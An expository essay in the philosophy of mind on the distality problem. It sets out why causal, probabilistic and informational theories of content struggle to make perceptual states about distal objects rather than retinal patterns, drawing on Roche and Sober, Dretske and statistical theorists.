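# The distality problem: why an inner state is about the object and not the retinal pattern

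## Which link in a causal chain an inner state is about

The distality problem in the philosophy of mind is to explain why perceptual states and simple thoughts are about objects in the world and not about the many other things that also cause them. Suppose that a person sees a dog. Light bounces off the dog's coat and enters the eye, a pattern forms on the retina, cells early in the visual system fire, and a further brain state, D, follows. Most people would say that D is about the dog. But the light, the retinal pattern and the early visual activity also cause D, so anyone who thinks that D is about the dog *because* the dog caused it needs to explain why D is not about those other causes.

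The dog is a distal cause of D, a cause out in the world. The retinal pattern is a proximal cause, one at or near the sense organs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a parallel case for hearing, where the candidates for what the state is about include the dog, the sound of its barking, the vibration of the eardrum and the motion of the stapes, a small bone in the ear.

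### Content, information and the crude causal theory

In philosophy, the *content* of a state is what it is about, or what must be true for it to be correct. The content of D is presumably that a dog is there. A state that occurs when its content is false is a *misrepresentation*, as when D occurs and no dog is there. A red octagon at a crossroads means stop because people agreed on that meaning, but nobody agreed on a meaning for D, and infants appear to perceive and think about things before they have any language. Causal theorists try to explain how a brain state could have content without such an agreement by looking at what causes the state.

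An example from Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper, which did much to start the recent debate, shows why causal accounts seemed promising. A photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin named Trudy, resembles both twins equally, so resemblance cannot make it a photograph of Judy. Apparently, it is a photograph of Judy because she played the right part in producing it. The example also raises a simple version of the distality problem, since the light that passed through the lens played a part too, and nobody takes the picture to be a photograph of that light.

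Many causal theorists put the point in terms of information. Roughly, one thing carries information about another when the second causes the first or reliably accompanies it, as fire does smoke. In this loose sense, D carries information about the dog, the retinal pattern and everything in between, though it tends to correlate more strongly with the nearer links. Information alone therefore does not determine which link D is about.

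In 1948, Paul Grice distinguished natural meaning, which spots have when they mean measles, from non-natural meaning, which sentences have. Natural meaning leaves no room for mistakes, at least on a strict understanding. If smoke in a forest means fire in this sense, then there was a fire, and if spots mean measles, the patient has measles. But a person can say "Colleen has measles" when Colleen is well. Thoughts are often false too, so their content has to be non-natural, and a causal theorist has to build it out of materials that look like natural meaning.

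The simplest account of what an inner state is about is what Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, which says that the content of a type of state is whatever reliably causes states of that type. Nobody accepts it, including Fodor, and one of its failures concerns error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who has a belief of a type that cats usually cause, but on this occasion a small fox caused it. We would ordinarily say that Joan mistook the fox for a cat. On a strict version of the crude theory, however, the fox's causing the belief is enough to include foxes in its content, which becomes something like *a cat or a small fox is present*. Joan's belief is then true, and so, for the same reason, is every other belief we would ordinarily call a mistake.

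The crude theory also fails to explain why the content of an inner state includes the object but not the retinal pattern. Garson notes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that cows reliably cause a person's mental representation of a cow, but so do cow-shaped retinal impressions.

The content of a perception has to fit with what the perceiver goes on to do, which is a problem for the view that perceptions are partly or wholly about retinal patterns. A person who sees a chair across the room may walk over and sit on it, which makes sense if the perception is of a solid object some distance away but not if it is of a pattern of firings in the retina. The view would also count some errors as correct perceptions. If a state D that we take to be about dogs were instead about a certain retinal pattern, a distant fox that cast the same pattern would make D correct, and only a fault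 between the retina and D could make it wrong.

### The fox, the worm and the retina

Three different questions about content tend to run together here, and a proposal that answers one of them may leave the others untouched.

The distality problem is the question of which link in a causal chain an inner state is about. For example, when a dog produces a pattern on the retina, the state could be about the dog or about the pattern.

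The disjunction problem, named by Fodor, is about alternative causes. Suppose that dogs cause D and that foxes seen far off in bad light cause it too. The problem is to explain why D means *dog*, so that the fox sighting is a mistake, and not *dog or distant fox*, so that it is correct. LSD, a well-placed microelectrode, or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" might also cause D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that the disjunction problem is slightly wider than the problem of error, because someone who thinks of dogs on hearing the question has made no mistake, yet the question should not figure in D's content.

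Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, distinguish the disjunction problem from the distality problem by how the candidate contents are related. In the disjunction problem the relation is logical. The presence of a dog *entails* that a dog or a distant fox is present, and both candidates concern the same moment. In the distality problem the relation is causal. The presence of a dog *causes* the retinal pattern, which usually comes later. The disjunction problem therefore concerns how broad the content is at one stage of the causal chain, while the distality problem concerns which stage the content belongs to.

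The property problem is easiest to see in a toad. When a worm crawls into view, a group of cells in the toad's midbrain, labelled T5(2), fires and sets off its prey-catching behaviour. Any object with the right shape and motion will make these cells fire, whether or not it is prey. Karen Neander, whose theory of content relies on the functions of sensory systems, held that the firing means roughly that a small elongated object is moving in the direction of its longest axis. Others think it means *worm*, and still others something like *edible snack*. They all agree that the state is about the thing on the ground in front of the toad, but disagree about which property of that thing the toad's brain represents. When an inedible strip of the right shape slides past lengthwise, the toad has made a mistake if the content is *edible snack*, but not if Neander is right.

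The toad has become the standard test case for theories of perceptual content, partly because the route from worm to behaviour is short and involves no language or teaching. It raises the distality problem just as the dog does. Photons, a worm-shaped impression on the retina and activity in the optic nerve all come between the worm and the neural firing. A theory on which the firing means *worm* still has to explain why it does not mean *worm-shaped retinal impression*.

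Garson reports that philosophers sometimes call the distality problem "horizontal" and the property problem "vertical", but they can disagree about which label fits a case. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, devised one such case against Neander. An insect turns red whenever it eats potassium, and toads that need potassium have evolved to snap at these insects only when they are red. The question is whether the toad's state is about a red speck or a potassium-rich snack. Schulte treats this as a version of the distality problem, following Carolyn Price, who spoke of a "far-out" version in which the danger is that the content is too remote from the perceiver. For Garson it is a vertical problem, because both parties already agree that the state is about the insect.

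Each is partly right. Potassium and redness are properties of one insect, but the potassium also causes the redness, so the two properties are at different points in a causal chain. Whether the case counts as "vertical" depends on whether we sort candidate contents by object or by place in the chain. The plainer name "property problem" makes clear which sorting is meant, though the insect is a borderline case under any name.

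The term "distality problem" is used in more than one way. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, observe that some authors use it for a kind of indeterminacy, where a theory allows too many contents at once. The crude causal theory has this fault, since it counts both the cow and the retinal impression as contents. Artiga and Sebastián are more worried about theories that select exactly one content at the wrong distance. Such a theory might imply, for instance, that cells in a face-sensitive region of the cortex represent earlier neural activity in the thalamus rather than faces. They call this the *wrong distality attribution problem*. Revising a theory to remove the indeterminacy can easily create this second problem.

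### Where the problem comes from

Roche and Sober trace the problem back at least to David Armstrong's 1968 book on the mind and Fred Dretske's 1981 *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. In a 1977 paper, Stampe separated the causes that fix a representation's content from those that merely bring the representation about, as a blow to the head might, and suggested that a thing's function could help to draw the line. Dretske replaced the bare causal connection with an informational one taken from the mathematical theory of information, and he too came to rely on functions.

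Fodor's "Semantics, Wisconsin Style" (1984) made the disjunction problem famous, although Dretske had discussed the substance of it a year earlier. Fodor's own solution, first published in 1987, explains what a thought is about by which causal laws depend on which others. By 1990 he was defending it against the charge that it implies thoughts are about stimulation at the senses, and Adams and Aizawa (1997), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*, disputed the two reasons he gave. Recent papers mostly call this second problem the distality problem or the problem of distal content. It is also called the "stopping problem", because something has to make the tracing of causes stop at the object, such as a dog.

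### What a solution has to do

A solution must first exclude causes that are too near. Roche and Sober distinguish the distality problem from what they call the solipsism problem, which a theory solves as soon as it allows beliefs about anything beyond the believer's own mind. A theory on which every perception is about the retina would solve the solipsism problem but would still be wrong. The theory must keep the retina out of D's content while still allowing other states to have proximal contents. An eye doctor can think about retinas, and some brain states may well represent other states of the brain or body, as Artiga and Sebastián point out.

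A theory of what an inner state is about must also exclude causes that are too remote. Suppose D is a state about a dog. The dog is in view because its owner left a gate open, and it exists because its parents met. Both events are part of D's causal history, as the retinal pattern is, but D is about neither of them. A rule such as "always take the more remote cause" would exclude the retinal pattern, but it would also exclude the dog in favor of these earlier events.

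A theory must also allow for the right sort of error. It can imply that a few types of belief are never false, but it fails if it implies this of all beliefs, or if D can be wrong only when something inside the head breaks down.

Finally, the account must not use any notion that presupposes meaning. Grice explained what a speaker means by an utterance through the speaker's intention to produce an effect in an audience. That may be a good account of speech, but it cannot explain where content comes from, because intentions themselves have content. This requirement is the easiest to break without noticing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the recurring problem with causal theories is that their ways of sorting causes risk presupposing meaning.

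An early and natural proposal, roughly Stampe's, is that a state is about whatever causes it under normal conditions. A tree adds one ring a year in normal weather, so in that sense twelve rings mean twelve years, even if a terrible season can spoil the count. Likewise, D would mean whatever causes it in good light, at a sensible distance, with nothing in the way and no drugs in the bloodstream. This rules out the fox in the fog and the LSD. It doesn't rule out the retinal pattern, because even in perfect light a dog causes D by way of one. It also doesn't rule out the question about Fido, which people can hear under normal conditions.

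Fodor raised two further objections in 1984. First, even if normal conditions are so strict that only dogs cause D when they hold, the account does not explain why D means *dog* rather than *dog in good light at close range*. Second, it does not explain why a content fixed in good light should carry over to bad light, since D could equally mean *dog* by day and *dog or fox* at dusk. Defining normal conditions as those in which D is correct would make the account circular, because correctness depends on content.

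Roche and Sober call handling disjunction and distality with a single theory "the hard problem". They pose it for theories that use only causes and probabilities, but there is a general reason to expect trouble. If an inner state D must covary strictly with whatever it is about, the retinal pattern looks like the best candidate, because the pattern is there whether a dog or a distant fox produced it. Loosening that requirement enough for D to be about the animal means that D might again mean the fox as well.

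## Why probability and correlation alone favour the nearest cause

Roche and Sober use a causal chain with four links to test theories of content that use only causes and probabilities. In their example, an owner leaves a gate open (Cd, the distal cause), so a dog gets out into the street (X, the presence of the dog). The dog produces a pattern on a passer-by's retina (Cp, the proximal cause), and the passer-by then goes into a certain brain state (B). A good theory should imply that the state's content is X.

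A *purely probabilistic causal theory*, as they define it, settles a state's content using only a list of candidate contents, each of which can cause the state, and the probabilities of those candidates and of B. The probabilities have to be objective, as frequencies are, because a theory that used people's degrees of belief would presuppose what it was meant to explain.

Roche and Sober assume that each link in the chain raises the probability of every later link. They also assume that each link *screens off* the earlier links from the later ones. For the retinal pattern this means that, once we know whether the pattern occurred, finding out whether a dog was there makes no further difference to the probability of B. In symbols, where Pr(B | Cp) is the probability of B given Cp:

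Pr(B | Cp & X) = Pr(B | Cp), and Pr(B | not-Cp & X) = Pr(B | not-Cp).

In the same way, the dog's presence screens off the open gate from the pattern and from B.

Roche and Sober's test is lenient. A theory can handle the distality problem if, on at least one assignment of probabilities that meets these conditions, however unrealistic, the content comes out as X and neither Cp nor Cd. For the disjunction problem, let Y be the presence of a distant fox, and suppose that the dog and the fox never appear together but that each is sometimes there when B occurs. Again, a theory needs only one assignment on which the content is X and neither Y nor *X or Y*. Passing means little, as Roche and Sober stress, but a theory that fails gives the wrong answer on every assignment that meets the conditions.

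### The eight theories

Roche and Sober consider eight theories, which come from applying four rules in two directions. The direction matters because Pr(X | B), the probability that a dog is there when the state occurs, can be high while Pr(B | X), the probability that the state occurs when a dog is there, is low. This happens, for example, when someone rarely notices dogs but never mistakes anything else for one.

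Maximum-probability theories require a probability of 1, as Dretske's theory of information did for Pr(X | B). Increase-in-probability theories require only that one thing makes the other more probable. This relation is mutual, so its two directions count as one theory, which leaves seven. Highest-probability theories select the most probable candidate. Highest-degree-of-confirmation theories select the candidate whose probability increases most, which Roche and Sober measure by subtracting the old probability from the new one.

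| The state is about whatever ... | Can the content be *dog* and not *dog or distant fox*? | Can it be the dog and not the retinal pattern? |
|---|---|---|
| is certain given B | no | no |
| makes B certain | yes | no |
| makes B more probable | yes | no |
| is most probable given B | no | yes |
| makes B most probable | yes | no |
| gains most in probability from B | yes | no |
| adds most to the probability of B | yes | no |

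Two of the failures in the last column are easy to see. If the state is about whatever makes B more probable, it is about every link in the chain, because every link makes B more probable. If the state is about whatever is certain given B, it can be about the dog only if it is also about the retinal pattern. This is because the dog makes no difference to B once the pattern is absent, so if B can occur without the pattern, it can also occur with neither the pattern nor the dog, and the dog is not certain given B.

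### Why a dog makes B less probable than the pattern does

Most of the other failures follow from one inequality: Pr(B | X) is lower than Pr(B | Cp). When a dog is there, the retinal pattern either occurs or does not, so the probability of B given the dog is

Pr(B | X) = Pr(Cp | X) × Pr(B | Cp & X) + Pr(not-Cp | X) × Pr(B | not-Cp & X).

Because the pattern screens off the dog, we can drop X from both probabilities of B on the right:

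Pr(B | X) = Pr(Cp | X) × Pr(B | Cp) + Pr(not-Cp | X) × Pr(B | not-Cp).

Pr(B | X) is therefore a weighted average of Pr(B | Cp) and Pr(B | not-Cp). Pr(B | Cp) is the higher of the two, because the pattern makes B more probable. So Pr(B | X) is lower than Pr(B | Cp) unless a dog always produces the pattern, which Roche and Sober's conditions rule out. Even if a dog always did, the two probabilities would only be equal, which would give no reason to select the dog over the pattern.

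One of their distributions shows the effect. B has a probability of 0.993 given the pattern and 0.103 without it, and a dog produces the pattern with a probability of 0.598. The weighted average, 0.598 × 0.993 + 0.402 × 0.103, is about 0.635, which matches their figure of 0.636 for Pr(B | X) up to rounding. Given the open gate, the probability of B is 0.421, and its base rate is 0.237. The probability of B gets closer to its base rate as the cause gets further back.

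Roche and Sober themselves argue from an identity that follows from the same screening-off condition. Call the amount that the dog adds to the probability of B, which is Pr(B | X) − Pr(B), the *gain* in B from X, and likewise for other pairs. Then

gain in B from X = (gain in Cp from X) × (gain in B from Cp) ÷ Pr(not-Cp).

In the example, Pr(Cp) is 0.151 and Pr(not-Cp) is 0.849, so the right side is 0.447 × 0.756 ÷ 0.849, or 0.398. Direct subtraction, 0.636 − 0.237, gives 0.399. By the same identity, the dog adds about 53 per cent of what the pattern adds (0.447 ÷ 0.849), and the gate, which gives the pattern a probability of 0.357, adds about 24 per cent.

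So the dog can never make B certain, and the retinal pattern is always the candidate that makes B most probable and adds most to its probability. The proof is longer for the theory that the state is about whatever gains most in probability from B, but the result is the same. In the example, B raises the probability of the pattern from 0.151 to 0.632, a gain of 0.481, and that of the dog from 0.252 to 0.676, a gain of 0.424.

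### The exception

The dog does have the highest final probability, 0.676 against 0.632 for the pattern and 0.637 for the gate. A theory on which the state is about whatever is most probable given B gets this case right, but for a questionable reason. In this distribution the pattern never occurs without a dog, so the dog's lead over the pattern comes entirely from occasions when B occurs with a dog present but no pattern. On those occasions, by the screening-off condition, the dog makes no difference to whether B occurs.

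The probability of a cause given B also depends on how common the cause is. Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the dronefly, a harmless insect that escapes predators because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose that bees and droneflies each set off a predator's bee-detecting state 60 per cent of the time, and that 60 per cent of these insects are droneflies and the rest are bees. A dronefly is then the more probable cause, yet the predator's avoidance makes sense only if the state means something like *bee* or *dangerous animal*. They object that, on such a view, killing some bees could change the content of an animal's state.

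The same theory cannot solve the disjunction problem. If distant foxes are sometimes present when B occurs, then *dog or distant fox* is more probable given B than *dog* is, whatever the exact probabilities.

### The hybrids and the odd measure

Combining the theories does not help. Roche and Sober form 120 hybrids that require a candidate to meet two or more of the seven conditions, and another 120 that require it to meet at least one of two or more. None of the 240 can handle both problems. A hybrid that requires a candidate to make B most probable can never select the dog over the pattern, whatever else it requires. A hybrid that accepts anything that makes B most probable *or* is most probable given B will always accept the pattern, and *dog or distant fox* as well.

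The trade-off is tighter than the table suggests, because some of the theories pass the disjunction test only on strange probability assignments. In the assignment that Roche and Sober use, a dog makes the state B certain, while a fox lowers its probability from a base rate of about 0.45 to 0.149. A fox that people mistake for a dog presumably makes B more probable, and Roche and Sober also define a stricter test that requires both animals to do so.

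The stricter test rules out the theory that the state is about whichever candidate's probability B raises most. Since the dog and the fox never appear together, the increase for *dog or distant fox* is the sum of the increases for each, which is larger than either if both are positive. The theories that still pass rank candidates by Pr(B | X), and they can never select the dog over the retinal pattern.

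Roche and Sober found one measure that handles both problems in their original form. It squares the probabilities before subtracting, scoring a candidate X as Pr(X | B)² − Pr(X)². In the distality example, the dog scores 0.393, the pattern 0.377 and the gate 0.277. Squaring gives more weight to the final probability, which is where the dog had its advantage.

They do not propose the measure as a theory of content. They call it "rather strange-looking", ask why one should square the probabilities and not cube them, and prove that it fails the stricter disjunction test. They take its success as some reason to keep looking for a better probabilistic theory. That seems fair, but the encouragement is weak, because the measure has no rationale of its own and its success is on one hand-picked assignment.

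### Correlation and mutual information

Philosophers often say "correlation" when they mean a high conditional probability. Roche and Sober point out that these are different things in statistics. For example, if A has a probability of 0.999 in general and 0.990 given C, its probability given C is high but its correlation with C is negative. They therefore test the standard measure of correlation, Pearson's coefficient, and find that it always favours the proximal cause too. In a chain where the proximal cause Cp screens off X from B, the correlation between X and B equals the correlation between X and Cp multiplied by the correlation between Cp and B. This product is smaller than the correlation between Cp and B unless X and Cp correlate perfectly. In their distality example, the correlations with B are about 0.75 for the pattern, 0.54 for the dog and 0.32 for the gate.

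The most general version of the argument uses *mutual information*, which measures how much, on average, learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose that we learn both whether the pattern occurred and whether a dog was there. We can count the information this gives us about B in two ways:

1. We start with the pattern and add whatever the dog tells us beyond that. By screening off, the dog adds nothing, so the total is the information that the pattern carries about B.
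2. We start with the dog and add whatever the pattern tells us beyond that. The addition cannot be negative, so the total is at least the information that the dog carries about B.

The two totals are the same quantity, so the pattern carries at least as much information about B as the dog does. This result, the data processing inequality, applies to any chain of this kind, including successive layers of an artificial neural network. In the example, the pattern carries about 0.38 bits of information about B, the dog 0.19 and the gate 0.07.

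### Usher, Eliasmith and Rupert

Several theorists have nevertheless based accounts of content on statistics. They dropped Dretske's demand for certainty and compared how strongly a state is connected to each thing it might be about. This leaves room for error, because a state can be about the candidate with the strongest connection to it even when something else caused it.

Robert Rupert proposed in 1999 that a mental term refers to the natural kind whose members are most effective at causing it. In *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), Usher held that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, he argued that such an account can explain misrepresentation without appealing to biological functions. Chris Eliasmith defends the statistical dependence hypothesis, that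 a neural state refers to the set of causes on which it depends most strongly across all stimulus conditions.

The theories of Rupert, Usher and Eliasmith are all close to the view that a state is about whatever makes it most probable. Rupert holds this view but limits the candidates to natural kinds. Usher and Eliasmith rank candidates by the ratio Pr(B | X) ÷ Pr(B), or by its logarithm, where B is the inner state and X is the candidate. Since Pr(B) is the same for every candidate, this gives the same order as ranking them by Pr(B | X), which always puts the retinal pattern above the dog.

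Artiga and Sebastián attribute to Usher the further condition that no other state of the organism makes the presence of a dog more probable than this state does. The condition explains why a state that any mammal sets off is not about dogs, even if dogs set it off most reliably. It does not help with distality, because a candidate must still make the state more probable than every rival does.

### Faces and the thalamus

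Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the wrong distality attribution problem with face cells in the fusiform face area, a region of the cortex. Suppose that a group of these cells fires selectively when a face is in view, and that a face is the most likely thing to be present when they fire. Most neuroscientists would say that the cells represent faces. But the signal reaches them through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and some structures there are also active whenever a face is in view. The cortical cells will normally depend on this activity even more strongly than on faces, so a purely statistical theory wrongly implies that they represent the thalamic activity.

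A defender could reply that if the cells mean *face*, they will correlate better with faces than with things that merely look like faces. Artiga and Sebastián doubt this because we detect faces by detecting things that look like faces, and we detect those by detecting simpler features, so at each step the correlation with the nearer item should be at least as good. Roche and Sober object that Artiga and Sebastián assert this without proving it. But for theories that rank causes by Pr(B | X), it follows from Roche and Sober's own inequality, provided that the activity in the thalamus screens off the face.

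Eliasmith anticipated this difficulty. In *Information and Metacognition*, Sebastián and Artiga quote him conceding that "the highest dependency of any given vehicle is probably with another vehicle", where a vehicle is a state that carries content. He proposes excluding any cause that falls under the system's computational description, which rules out the thalamus. Artiga and Sebastián reply that philosophers commonly define computations over representations, so this remedy may presuppose what it should explain. It also fails to exclude photons, which are outside the brain, and it wrongly prevents one brain state from ever representing another to which it is computationally connected.

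Rupert's restriction to natural kinds faces a similar objection. If types of neural activity are natural kinds, the problem remains, and if they are not, no thought could be about them. Usher allows only objects as candidates, which excludes things like a glimpse of a dog in the dark. Dan Ryder, in a reply to Sebastián and Artiga, points out that theorists choose such restrictions because they match the categories we already find natural, and a theory of content ought to explain why we represent things in those categories. In all three theories, the restriction, rather than the statistics, excludes the nearer causes.

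In another reply, Rosa Cao challenges the assumption that nearer causes correlate better. The same face produces very different retinal patterns in different light and from different angles, and these converge on one state higher up in the visual system. That state may therefore correlate more closely with faces than with any particular retinal pattern. Dretske had already appealed to this sort of convergence.

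Cao's point is correct, but how much it helps depends on the measure. Suppose a face produces one of ten equally common patterns in the thalamus 90% of the time, nothing else produces those patterns, and the state in the cortex occurs exactly when one of them does. Given the state, the probability of a face is 1 and the probability of each pattern is only 0.1. The probability of the state, however, is 1 given any one of the patterns and 0.9 given a face. Convergence therefore favours the face on Pr(X | B), which does not solve the disjunction problem, but each pattern still scores higher than the face on Pr(B | X), the measure Rupert uses.

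Sebastián and Artiga reply that the state correlates at least as well with the disjunction of the ten patterns (one or another of them occurring) as it does with the face. In this example the state and the disjunction match perfectly. No single pattern screens off the face from the state, since the face can also produce the state through a different pattern. But the disjunction does screen off the face, and the earlier inequalities apply to it.

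Ryder similarly corrected one of Sebastián and Artiga's examples. They had argued that a state for red moving objects correlates better with an earlier state for motion than with red moving objects themselves. Ryder noted that this fails if many moving things are not red, because the motion state will then often occur without the later one. But the later state does correlate better with the *conjunction* of the earlier states for motion and redness than with red moving objects, and they accepted the correction.

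Complexity might be a reason to exclude the disjunction of patterns. Roche and Sober explore something like this in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, using the Akaike information criterion, which scores a model by how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for each adjustable parameter. They compare two models of what causes a certain neural state in a frog. In one, the cause is flies, and the only parameter is how much a fly raises the probability of the state. In the other, the causes are ten different retinal states, each with its own parameter. If the data have a probability of 1/10 on the fly model and 9/10 on the retinal model, the fly model scores −3.303 and the retinal model −10.105, so the fly model does better despite its poorer fit.

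The result depends on the retinal states having different effects. If all ten raise the probability by the same amount, the retinal model needs only one parameter, and its score rises to −1.105, better than the fly model's. Roche and Sober think unequal effects are more realistic. In any case, they use the criterion to estimate which hypothesis about the causes of the frog's state will best predict new data, and they explicitly set aside the question of what gives the state its content.

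## Dretske's appeal to several routes from one object

Roche and Sober's proofs assume a single chain, in which the dog affects the brain state only through one retinal pattern. Fred Dretske argued in 1986 that things are different when an animal can detect the same object in more than one way. His argument relies on a strict definition of information from his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*.

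### Information as certainty

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restates the definition. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

Pr(s is F | r and k) = 1, and Pr(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain.

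The term k may seem to break the rule against presupposing meaning, since knowledge has content. Dretske replies that the receiver got this knowledge from earlier signals, so we can apply the definition to those signals in turn until k is no longer needed.

Dretske had several reasons for requiring certainty. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog, at 0.91, and that it is hungry, also at 0.91, but not that it is a hungry dog, because the probability of both might be as low as 0.82. Information could also be lost along a chain. If C gives B a probability of 0.91 and B gives A a probability of 0.91, C may give A a probability of only 0.83, although every step met the threshold. Dretske wanted a copy of a copy to carry the same information about the original, a requirement he called the xerox principle. He also wanted to keep information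 close to knowledge. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

Certainty is a demanding standard, because almost any signal could have an unusual cause. Dretske answers that we measure probabilities against background conditions that we hold fixed. A voltmeter's spring could break, but engineers ignore this when they treat the meter as reliable. Similarly, he assigns zero probability to a normal adult hallucinating an entire football game.

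Dretske admits that the choice of background conditions is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. The state D carries the information that a dog is there if we treat distant foxes as too unlikely to count, but not if we let them count. But if D can only occur by way of a certain retinal pattern, then on either choice D carries the information that this pattern occurred.

Dretske's definition of informational content does not single out one link in a causal chain, and he did not intend it to. If the sound at a person's ear carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then by the xerox principle the sound also carries the information that someone is pressing the button. Something other than the definition has to explain why the person hears the bell and not the pressing of the button.

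### Why we hear the bell and not the eardrum

Dretske's "Sensation and Perception" (1981, ch. 6) begins with a distinction between two ways of carrying information. A signal carries the information that a thing has some property in *digital* form if it carries no more specific information about that thing, and in *analog* form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries the information that the cup has coffee in it digitally. A photograph carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and the cup's shape. For Dretske, experience is like the photograph, and forming a belief means extracting one piece of information and discarding the rest.

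He illustrates this with a speedometer connected to a device that plays four tones, one for each range of speeds. The pointer can register any whole speed from 0 to 99 miles per hour. The third tone sounds whenever the speed is from 25 to 49, so it carries the information that the car's speed is in that range, but not that it is 43.

Discarding detail in this way does not solve the distality problem. The third tone carries the information that the car's speed is from 25 to 49, but also that the pointer is between those two marks. The tone loses as much detail about the pointer as about the car. Dretske remarks in a note that digital information about one thing may still be nested in information about another.

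Dretske's remarks on combining the senses are more useful. An upright post seen with the head tilted can produce the same retinal pattern as a tilted post seen with the head upright, so the pattern alone does not carry the information that the post is upright. Our experience carries this information because the brain combines signals from the retina with signals about the position of the body, head and eyes. An experience can therefore carry information about an object that no single sense organ supplies.

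Dretske holds that a person perceives the object about which the experience carries information in the right way. He excludes causes that are too remote by appealing to an asymmetry. When someone presses a button that rings a bell, the listener's experience carries information about the button only because the button is connected to the bell, but its information about the bell does not depend on that connection. If a fault made the bell ring by itself, the listener would still hear the bell.

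Dretske appeals to constancy mechanisms to exclude causes that are too near, such as the eardrum. These are sensory processes that give the same output for the same object property even when the stimulation varies. Many different vibrations can produce the same experience of a bell, just as many retinal patterns produce the same state in Cao's example of the face. This excludes each single vibration as what the experience is about, but not the disjunction of them all.

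### One sensor and the bacterium

Information in Dretske's sense, like Grice's natural meaning, is never false, so it does not explain misrepresentation by itself. Dretske compares brain states to marks on a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because marks of that type have the job of carrying this information, and a particular patch keeps its meaning even if the mapmaker put it in the wrong place. People give marks on maps their job, but in 1981 Dretske thought that brain states acquire theirs during learning. In "Misrepresentation" (1986) he asked whether biological functions could give brain states their job, so that a state would mean whatever it has the function of indicating, or carrying information about.

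His test case was a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets, called magnetosomes. As de Sá Pereira (2023) explains in *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, these line up with the earth's magnetic field and so steer the bacterium down, away from surface water with a toxic amount of oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby, pointing the opposite way, can steer it up into that water and kill it.

Something has gone wrong for the bacterium, but it is unclear whether its magnetic state is mistaken. The state is mistaken if it means that oxygen-poor water, or geomagnetic north, lies in a certain direction, but correct if it means only that the magnetic field around the bacterium points that way. The sensor's function could be to indicate any of these. Dretske concluded, in a passage that Garson quotes, that there is "no clear and unambiguous capacity for misrepresentation at this level". He would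 say the same of a worm that detects light with a single cluster of cells under its skin.

A car speedometer, like the bacterium, has a single route to what it measures, since it registers how fast the axle turns and not how fast the car moves. Dretske still says that it represents the car's speed, because people designed it to do so and recalibrate the dial when they fit larger tyres. De Sá Pereira reports that Dretske treats the role of the axle as a fact about the representation and not as part of what it represents. The bacterium has no designer to settle the question this way, so its trouble comes from more than the number of its sensors.

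The philosopher Tyler Burge draws the stronger conclusion that such organisms react to stimulation without representing anything. In his view, giving their states accuracy conditions explains nothing further about their behaviour. Dretske and Burge disagree about whether the bacterium represents anything, but neither gives it a definite distal content.

### Two routes to a rattlesnake

Suppose next that an animal can detect the same object F by two kinds of stimulus, S1 and S2, each enough to produce the same inner state R. Dretske allows S1 and S2 to reach different senses or the same one. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that detects rattlesnakes by sight and by sound. When R occurs, the rat may have seen the snake without hearing it, or heard it without seeing it.

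To see why this matters, suppose that a snake is near on one evening in ten. When it is, the rat sees it with a probability of 0.6 and, independently, hears it with a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that these sights and sounds never occur without a snake, and that nothing else produces R. When a snake is near, the rat misses both signs on 20 per cent of evenings (0.4 × 0.5), so it enters R on the other 80 per cent.

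Given R, it is certain that a snake is near, so R carries the information that one is. But the probability that the rat saw the snake is only 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75, and the probability that it heard the snake is 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.63, so R does not carry the information that S1 occurred, or that S2 did. If there were only one route, R could not occur without that route's stimulus, and so R would also carry the information that the stimulus occurred.

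Dretske concluded that R can indicate the snake without indicating the intermediate conditions by which the rat detects it. As Garson presents the argument, R cannot be about S1 or S2, because it is connected to both in just the same way and choosing one would be arbitrary, so it seems to be about the snake.

The obvious objection is the one Sebastián and Artiga raised about faces. R could mean *S1 or S2*, since one or the other certainly occurred, given R.

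### Learning a new sign

Dretske anticipated the objection. He replied that some animals can learn new signs of the things they detect, so they have no fixed list of stimuli. Suppose the kangaroo rat often smells something when it sees or hears a rattlesnake, and after a while the smell alone is enough to produce R. Suppose also that the smell, S3, reaches the rat on half the evenings when a snake is near, independently of the other signs, and never when no snake is near. The probabilities then change as follows.

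| What may have occurred | Probability given R, before learning | Probability given R, after learning |
|---|---|---|
| A snake was near | 1 | 1 |
| S1, the sight | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| S2, the sound | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| S1 or S2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| S1 or S2 or S3 | 1 | 1 |

After the rat has learned the smell, R no longer carries the information that S1 or S2 occurred, because R sometimes occurs when the rat has only smelled the snake. R still carries the information that a snake is near. Dretske argued that if R has one meaning throughout the rat's life, that meaning cannot be *S1 or S2*, or any other list of stimuli that the rat can extend by learning.

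The last row shows how much the argument depends on the list of signs being endless. The disjunction *S1 or S2 or S3* is certain given R at both times, because it is true whenever *S1 or S2* is. Learning therefore rules out *S1 or S2* but not this longer disjunction. Dretske would say that the rat could learn a fourth sign, and then a fifth. But a rat's senses can tell apart only so many smells, sights and sounds, and it may be able to associate only some of them with snakes. If so, there is a disjunction of every stimulus that could come to produce R through learning, and R will carry the information that one of these occurred for as long as the rat lives.

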